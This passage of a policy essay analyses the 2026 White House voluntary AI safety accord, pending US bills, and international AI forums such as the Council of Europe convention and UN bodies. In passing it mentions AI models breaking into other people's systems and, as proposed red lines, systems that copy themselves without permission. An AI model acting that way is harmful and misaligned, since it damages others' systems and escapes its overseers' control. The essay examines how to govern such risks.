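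The strongest reply to this is that Trump may have sought the accord because pressure for a law was rising. He and Johnson called the executives to Washington during the worst run of AI incidents so far, five weeks before congressional elections. Without an accord, they would have had nothing to show voters, and some Republicans might have looked for a bill to support. That is plausible, but nobody has produced evidence of a Republican who was about to do so and then stopped. Hawley, the Republican most open to binding rules, wanted them as much as before. He had earlier said he was glad the administration was doing some testing informally and wanted to make sure it continued, so he saw a voluntary practice as a reason to legislate.

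There is also little sign that campaigners relaxed. Two weeks after the signing, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described the accord alongside the launch of Team Human, a public movement demanding an international agreement to slow AI down.

### The deadlines of December 2026

The September text contained no dates. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the six signatories, now with SpaceX in place of xAI, which it owns, and the White House published a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists what each company agreed to do:

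| Deadline | What each company is to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to check that models are safe |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check compliance |

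The accord is therefore a little harder than it was in September, though still voluntary, since anyone can see on 1 January whether a company has named an auditor. But hiring an auditor is easier than completing an audit, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House statement is also softer about the directors. According to the text quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to have" the directors' committee meet.

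The timetable creates a new way for the commitments to crowd out binding rules. Undecided legislators can now say they would rather see the first audits before they vote, and because the audits have no date, the wait could be long. Treaty supporters had a similar reason to wait for the forest forum's review, but that review was scheduled for 2005.

### The case for starting with promises

Speed is the best argument for voluntary commitments. The six companies signed the accord two weeks after Johnson announced the meeting, and had a timetable nine weeks after that. California took almost two years to go from Wiener's first bill to a law in force. Even if the Senate had passed Warner's bill on 29 September, the House would have had to vote, and the new board would have had to hire staff and write standards before it could enforce any. Models are already breaking into other people's systems,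 so a modest check this winter may be worth more than a better one in 2028.

Legislators can also learn what works from voluntary commitments. According to Wang and colleagues, such commitments let companies try out different methods, pursue safety goals without worrying mainly about legal risk, and use one approach in countries with different laws. Tillis's plan for Congress depends on legislators learning this way, because he wants the industry to develop rules before legislators make some of them binding. California's experience partly supports him. Its legislature adopted a practice that several companies had tested and left out audits, which few had tried. If the accord's signatories now hire auditors and the audits go well, opponents will find it harder to call an audit requirement impractical.

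Legislators can learn from voluntary commitments only if they can see the results. They learned less than they could have from the 2023 commitments because companies published so little. More than a year later, researchers often could not tell whether a company had failed to act or just hadn't reported what it did. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that commitments be precise, suit the kind of company making them, and require evidence that outsiders can verify. An auditor's report that only the directors read would help the company and perhaps its customers, but it would not help Congress write a law.

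How much the accord has to achieve depends on how much it might reduce the chance of a federal law. Suppose that such a law would be worth 100 and would replace the accord if it passed. If the accord reduced the chance of a law passing soon from 5% to 2%, it would be worthwhile as long as its own value was more than about 3. If it reduced the chance from 30% to 20%, its value would have to be more than 12.5. The lower figures are more realistic for 2026, given the positions of Trump and Johnson. They would be a poor guide for a later Congress or president who wanted a law, so an accord that is harmless now could still do damage if people continued to treat it as sufficient.

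### Bills before Congress

No federal law had replaced the voluntary system when the White House announced the December dates. Senator Brian Schatz, who sponsored Warner's bill with him, had wanted Congress to take up the subject in the session after the November election. By September members had proposed or were drafting several other measures:

| Sponsors | Main provisions |
|---|---|
| Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Public safety frameworks, including whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk; no state laws on AI development for three years |
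| Senators Thune, Klobuchar and Cruz | Catastrophic risks; the sponsors had not released a text |
| Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | An Energy Department programme to test advanced AI |
| Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | A "kill switch" in powerful models; federal power to order shutdowns |

None of the bills had enough support to pass, and Roll Call's reporting gives little reason to blame voluntary commitments. Members disagreed about whether a federal law should override state laws, how strict it should be and which agency should enforce it. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard, while Cruz wanted federal standards to address the patchwork of state laws.

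The Obernolte–Trahan bill would require AI companies to publish safety frameworks nationwide, as California already does. But its three-year ban on state laws would stop states from going further, and could suspend the rules that California and New York have already passed. As a binding federal law, it could displace state rules more effectively than the White House Accord, which leaves them in force.

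## Intergovernmental agreements on AI since 2019

Since the OECD adopted its non-binding AI principles in 2019, governments have also negotiated about AI in the G7, the United Nations, the Council of Europe and a series of summits. They have produced many declarations and one treaty, which is not yet in force. Having so many forums may let governments avoid binding rules, although the rivalry between the United States and China might have prevented such rules anyway.

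### How extra forums can weaken agreements

Governments join international bodies partly to be seen acting. Suppose being seen to act is worth 5 to a government, and the only body available has rules that impose a burden of 4. The government joins, for a net gain of 1. Then a second body opens, with rules that impose a burden of only 1. If the public gives the same credit for joining either, the government gains 4 by choosing the second, and the stricter body loses a member. If joining the second body earned credit worth only 1.5, the government would gain just 0.5 there and would stay in the first. Forum shopping therefore does most harm when outsiders can't easily tell a demanding body from an undemanding one.

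More forums also take up more staff time and attention. Each has its own meetings, drafts and reporting forms, and a foreign ministry with three people working on AI cannot prepare properly for six forums. Nobody is clearly responsible for the whole problem, so officials in each forum can assume that another forum is handling the hard part.

Eyal Benvenisti and George Downs, in *The Empire's New Clothes* (2007), argue that powerful states benefit from this fragmentation and often promote it. Weak states have most influence when they can form coalitions across subjects, for example by trading support on patents for support on farming. Narrow, separate bodies make such trades difficult. Powerful states can afford to send experts to every meeting, and can move a subject elsewhere when a body becomes too responsive to its weaker members. They also escape blame for the resulting muddle because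 nobody seems to have designed it. The argument explains who gains from fragmentation better than why any particular forum exists, since governments also create forums because they care about different parts of a problem.

Defenders of multiple forums reply that having several lets governments experiment and get around a veto. In 1996, governments reviewing a UN weapons convention by consensus could agree only on limited restrictions on landmines. Canada invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and in December 1997 more than 120 of them signed a complete ban. In this case the new forum produced the hard agreement, although the United States, Russia and China stayed out.

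Governments have created enough forums on climate change for researchers to compare them. Rowan (2019), in *Participation and cooperation in global climate governance*, counts more than 60 institutions that governments created outside the UN process. Their number grew steadily from the early 2000s as the UN talks stalled. Rowan argues that two groups of governments were dissatisfied with those talks for opposing reasons. Some found the talks too slow and joined bodies that help countries carry out ambitious policies, such as one that helps design carbon markets. Others feared that the talks would produce costly obligations and joined negotiating bodies where they could work against them.

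Rowan (2021), in *Does Institutional Proliferation Undermine Cooperation?*, compared membership in 63 of these institutions with countries' targets under the Paris Agreement. Membership in general was unrelated to how ambitious the targets were, but members of bodies designed to help with implementation tended to have more ambitious targets. This does not show that membership raised any country's target, because governments that are keener to act may both join such bodies and promise more. Comparing countries would also miss an effect that lowered every target together. Still, the result suggests that what forums do matters more than how many there are.

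### AI forums in late 2026

| Forum | Members | Main output | Legal force | Latest action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | 38 member countries; 10 others and the EU also back its principles | AI principles, 2019 | None | Revised the principles in 2024; has run the reporting scheme for the G7 code since 2025 |
| G7 Hiroshima process | 7 countries and the EU | Code of conduct for AI developers, 2023 | None | Companies published their first reports on the code in 2025 |
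| AI summits | By invitation: 28 countries and the EU signed in 2023, more than 80 countries and organisations in 2026 | Declarations | None | New Delhi declaration, February 2026; next summit planned for Geneva in 2027 |
| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Yearly report on the evidence | None | General Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 |
| UN global dialogue | All UN members | Summaries by the co-chairs | None | Sessions scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027 |
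| Council of Europe convention | 21 signatories | Treaty on AI and human rights, 2024 | Binding once in force | The EU ratified in May 2026, and nobody else had by late October |

The AI summits have grown to include more countries and a broader range of subjects. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, where governments including the United States and China acknowledged that the most powerful models could cause catastrophic harm. The Seoul summit of May 2024 is best known for the companies' safety commitments. By the French summit in February 2025, the official title had changed from "safety" to "action", and much of the discussion concerned investment. The United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration. A year later, both endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which dealt largely with spreading the benefits of AI and described its measures as voluntary.

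The Bletchley declaration imposed no obligations, so later summits had little depth to lose as membership widened. They did lose a clear focus on safety. An international scientific report on AI risks that governments commissioned at Bletchley has continued, and it may prove more useful than the declarations.

Most countries were absent from the early forums. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN. Only the G7 countries had taken part in all seven, and 118 countries, about three fifths of the UN's members, had taken part in none. The new UN bodies therefore filled a gap in representation.

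The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025 and gave them little power. The panel's reports must be relevant to policy but cannot recommend any, and neither body may cover military uses of AI. Their mandates resemble those of the empty institutions that Dimitrov described in forest policy. But the UN's climate panel has a similar rule against prescribing policy, and its findings have still informed treaty talks, as expert assessments did for the ozone layer. The new panel's usefulness will depend on whether governments with the power to negotiate use its reports. The United States voted against the appointment of the panel's members, which the Assembly approved by 117 votes to 2.

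### How the Council of Europe's convention became weaker

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member countries, separate from the European Union. Countries outside Europe can join its treaties, and its 2001 convention on cybercrime has members around the world. The Council began work on an AI treaty in the spring of 2022, with the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel as non-voting observers.

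The negotiators published or leaked enough drafts to show what changed:

| Draft | Private companies | National security | Banned uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Covered in the same way as public bodies | Only national defence excluded | A list, including some social scoring |
| January 2023 | Covered | Only national defence excluded | No list |
| December 2023 | Three competing options | Several competing exemptions | Each country would set up a way to ban uses |
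| Final text, 2024 | Each country chooses how to address their risks | Exempt | Left to each country |

The first version, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), was the chair's proposal, so it does not show what governments would have accepted. It would have banned public authorities from using AI to identify people by their physical characteristics or infer their emotions. Six months later, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) dropped the bans but still covered public and private actors.

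According to *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which is based partly on interviews with people involved, American officials said from the beginning that they could accept binding rules only for public bodies and companies working on their behalf. Congress had passed no general AI law, and the president's existing powers reached little further than federal agencies. At the United States' request, the drafting moved into closed meetings of governments, which excluded the campaign groups and companies that had been taking part.

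In June 2023, Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* published the wording of an American compromise. The treaty would cover public bodies, and each government could declare whether it also applied to companies. Countries normally join a whole treaty and announce their exceptions, so a government that wanted to leave companies out would have had to exempt them openly from a human rights treaty. Under the American version, it had only to stay silent. Euractiv and Hoxtell both name Britain and Canada as supporters, but Euractiv adds Israel and Hoxtell adds Japan.

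The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a country opted out. The December draft (Council of Europe, 2023) still listed the rival options side by side, and Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* described a stalemate over them.

Hoxtell concludes that the American approach prevailed, but the final text is somewhat stronger than the proposal of June 2023. The convention (Council of Europe, 2024) requires every party to address the risks that private companies create. Each party must also declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles to companies or take "other appropriate measures", a requirement the Commission had pressed for. Governments can therefore no longer stay silent about how they will treat companies, but the duty to address risks is so vague that they could satisfy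 it by doing very little.

American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly so that governments that use AI for repression could not join without accepting limits on their security services. EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to include it in the treaty. The final text exempts national security, on the understanding that countries will respect international law.

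In this case of lowest-common-denominator lock-in, two reluctant parties objected to different things. The United States would have accepted rules for public bodies and national security, and the EU would have accepted rules for public bodies and companies. Each secured the exclusion it wanted, so the remaining firm obligations cover only ordinary public bodies, which is less than either side had been willing to accept.

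The convention therefore required little change from its two main negotiators, which makes it an easy agreement by the standard of depth, even though it is legally binding. EU officials knew that complying with the AI Act would satisfy the treaty, and the American position matched an executive order already in force. Business representatives attended far fewer meetings once a consolidated draft appeared in July 2023. According to Hoxtell, they had realised early on that the treaty would create no new direct obligations for them.

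Many critics pointed out gaps in the Council of Europe's AI convention during the talks. In ARTICLE 19's *Open letter to Council of Europe AI Convention negotiators*, a coalition of campaign groups asked governments to cover companies equally and reject a blanket exemption for national security. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly unanimously approved an opinion that called the separate treatment of companies "a significant loophole".

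The United States had no vote, so a stronger treaty was possible in principle, but Germany, France, Spain and several other EU countries preferred a weaker one with more members. That choice made little difference at home, where the AI Act already applied, but it lowered the standard for countries without such a law. In return, the United States signed in September 2024. Hoxtell considers US ratification highly unlikely under President Trump, so the Europeans gave up a stronger text for a signature that may never bind the United States. They could not have been sure of this while Biden was president, and Britain, Canada and Japan might also have refused a stronger treaty.

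### Ratification and later strengthening

On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories to the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May. But a leaflet that the Council of Europe issued after that ratification has the words "A global framework in place", from which a reader could easily conclude that the treaty already applied.

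The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member countries of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member of the Council, and none of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately. At least three of the 15 Council members that have signed must therefore ratify, along with one more signatory. Even if four signatories ratified on the last day of 2026, the treaty would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

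Three signatories have declared how they will deal with companies. The EU will apply the treaty's principles to companies through the AI Act, Norway will apply the principles in full, and Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". The American approach left Norway free to do less, but it has so far made no difference there.

Governments could strengthen the convention in four ways:

- They could amend it, but every party must accept an amendment before it takes effect. One government can therefore block a change for all the others, whereas a two-thirds majority could tighten the ozone limits.
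- A group of keen countries could add a separate protocol on companies. The convention's preamble allows for further instruments, and the Council's cybercrime treaty has gained two protocols this way.
- Each country can change its declaration on companies at any time, though it can weaken the declaration as easily as strengthen it.
- The parties will meet regularly once the treaty is in force, and each must report on what it has done within two years of joining. PACE hopes that these reports, peer pressure and a broad reading of the text will raise standards over time.

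The main text is thus fixed, but the keenest countries can still go further. Hoxtell points out that the first to ratify will write the rules for the meetings and decide how much everyone must disclose. They will face the same dilemma as the negotiators, because strict reporting requirements would make the treaty more effective but could discourage others from joining.

### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

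On 22 September 2025, as leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines, signed by more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations. The signatories asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that would never be allowed, with strong enforcement. The statement left the choice of red lines to governments, but the organisers gave examples, including AI control of nuclear weapons, help with making biological weapons, and systems that copy themselves without permission. They wanted a treaty to contain a clear list of prohibitions, a way to verify compliance and an independent body to oversee it.

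This was a request for a hard agreement, which the organisers hoped to advance through existing forums. They suggested that willing governments raise it at the New Delhi summit and in the UN's new dialogue, then begin treaty negotiations through a General Assembly resolution or a joint statement.

The forums were poorly suited to producing an enforceable agreement. The New Delhi declaration was voluntary and contained no prohibitions. The UN dialogue's founding resolution provides for summaries by the co-chairs, so its first session could not have adopted a binding text. The dialogue also excludes military uses, including autonomous weapons and AI in nuclear command. Governments already had a separate forum for autonomous weapons, under the same consensus-based convention in which they had failed to agree on a landmine ban. In late 2025 the General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks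 of AI in nuclear command systems, but it was non-binding and several nuclear powers voted against it. As of early December 2026, governments have not concluded the enforceable agreement requested in the call.

The deadline would have been very hard to meet in any forum, because it allowed just over 15 months. The ozone negotiators took 30 months to get from the Vienna conference to the Montreal Protocol, and they started with a mandate and a partial draft. The Council of Europe took almost two years from its negotiating mandate to adopt a treaty that required little.

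The United States also rejected the idea of such an agreement outright. Two days after the call, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that his government rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI, and he repeated the point in New Delhi. He objected to global governance of AI in general, rather than arguing that the existing weak forums were enough, as a government using them to avoid a treaty would be expected to do. His objection would have been an obstacle to red lines even if none of the forums had existed.

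### One central body or several

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, compares a single international AI body with a fragmented system, using the history of trade, environmental and security institutions.

| Consideration | What it favours | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | One body | Governments find a body with wide authority harder to ignore |
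| Cost of taking part | One body | Small countries cannot afford to follow many negotiations |
| Speed | Several bodies | A central institution is slow to create and hard to change |
| Depth | Several bodies | Bringing everyone into one agreement tends to weaken its rules |
| Forum shopping | Depends on the design | It can help governments avoid rules or escape a deadlock |
| Coordination | Depends on the design | One body can coordinate policy, but separate bodies may also learn to divide the work |

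They concluded that a well-designed central body covering a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in an inadequate one might be worse than fragmentation. They expected fragmentation to continue and recommended watching whether the separate bodies organised themselves or proved inadequate.

By 2025 there was some evidence that easy agreements on AI can both help later agreements and get in the way of harder ones. The OECD collects companies' reports on how they follow the G7's code of conduct. The Council of Europe's AI convention takes its definition of AI largely from the OECD, so companies don't have to deal with a third definition in addition to the OECD's and the EU's. But none of these bodies can enforce a limit on dangerous AI. The convention is modest, yet it can be as hard to change as a large institution because any party can veto an amendment.

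More recent writers disagree about whether to begin with modest agreements. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the Council of Europe talks, argued that AI rules should be binding but leave each country room to adapt them to its own laws. Hoxtell adds that a flexible treaty gives countries with little experience of AI regulation an easy way to start. The Council has developed a voluntary method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, and a training session on it in June 2025 drew about 100 participants from 30 countries. In Rowan's climate data, this kind of practical help was associated with more ambitious targets. Hoxtell also expects that if a few important countries ratify the treaty, they could persuade others to join, because those others would want a say in how the parties apply it.

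After talks on a plastics treaty collapsed in August 2025, Kim and Bridgewater (2025) argued in *Environmental treaties are paralysed* that consensus limits agreements to what the least willing countries will accept, and that the resulting bodies seldom close even when they fail. Officials would rather appear to make progress than admit that years of work produced little. Most of these bodies are also short of money, so those that achieve little use resources that others could have used. Kim and Bridgewater recommend voting, agreements among smaller groups of countries, and closing institutions that no longer serve a purpose.

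Their subject is the environment, where some treaties are decades old, while most AI forums have existed for only a few years. The advice is still useful for AI because an expiry date is easier to include at the start than to add later. Governments could, for instance, create a forum for five years and require a new decision to continue it. But a date alone is not enough, since governments let the forest forum continue after its five-year review failed.

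### Whether the forums displaced a treaty

A general treaty on dangerous AI seems to have been unattainable between 2019 and 2026. No draft had the support of both the United States and China. The Biden administration was willing to sign a human rights treaty only if it largely exempted private companies, which build the most powerful models, and the Trump administration opposes global governance of AI altogether. China took part in the Bletchley summit but not in the Council of Europe talks, and in July 2025 it proposed a new world AI organisation. The two governments have agreed on at least one narrow point. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, though they provided no way to check compliance.

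Rivalry of this kind would probably have left a gap even if the OECD, the G7 and the summits had not taken up AI. Those forums partly filled it with shared definitions, scientific reports and regular contact between officials. The new UN bodies also included countries that the earlier forums had left out. Fragmentation may suit the United States, as Benvenisti and Downs would predict, but its officials have opposed central rules openly and have not needed other forums to conceal their opposition.

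The Council of Europe convention is a clearer case of crowding out, on a smaller scale. The record shows who weakened the text and why, and the amendment rule makes the text hard to change. Without the effort to keep the United States in, the European members might have made a treaty that covered companies by default. How much this would have added is uncertain, because the AI Act already binds companies in the EU, and Norway has accepted the stricter option anyway. The weaker treaty would mainly hurt people in countries that join it, have no comparable law and choose the looser option for companies.

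The forums could do more harm if the major powers' positions change. If a future American government were willing to discuss enforceable limits, officials who preferred to wait could cite the UN dialogue's 2027 session or the next summit as a reason to delay. Countries that want red lines could avoid that delay by drafting a treaty among themselves now, as the supporters of the landmine ban did. The treaty would not bind the United States or China at first, but it would give their negotiators a text to start from.
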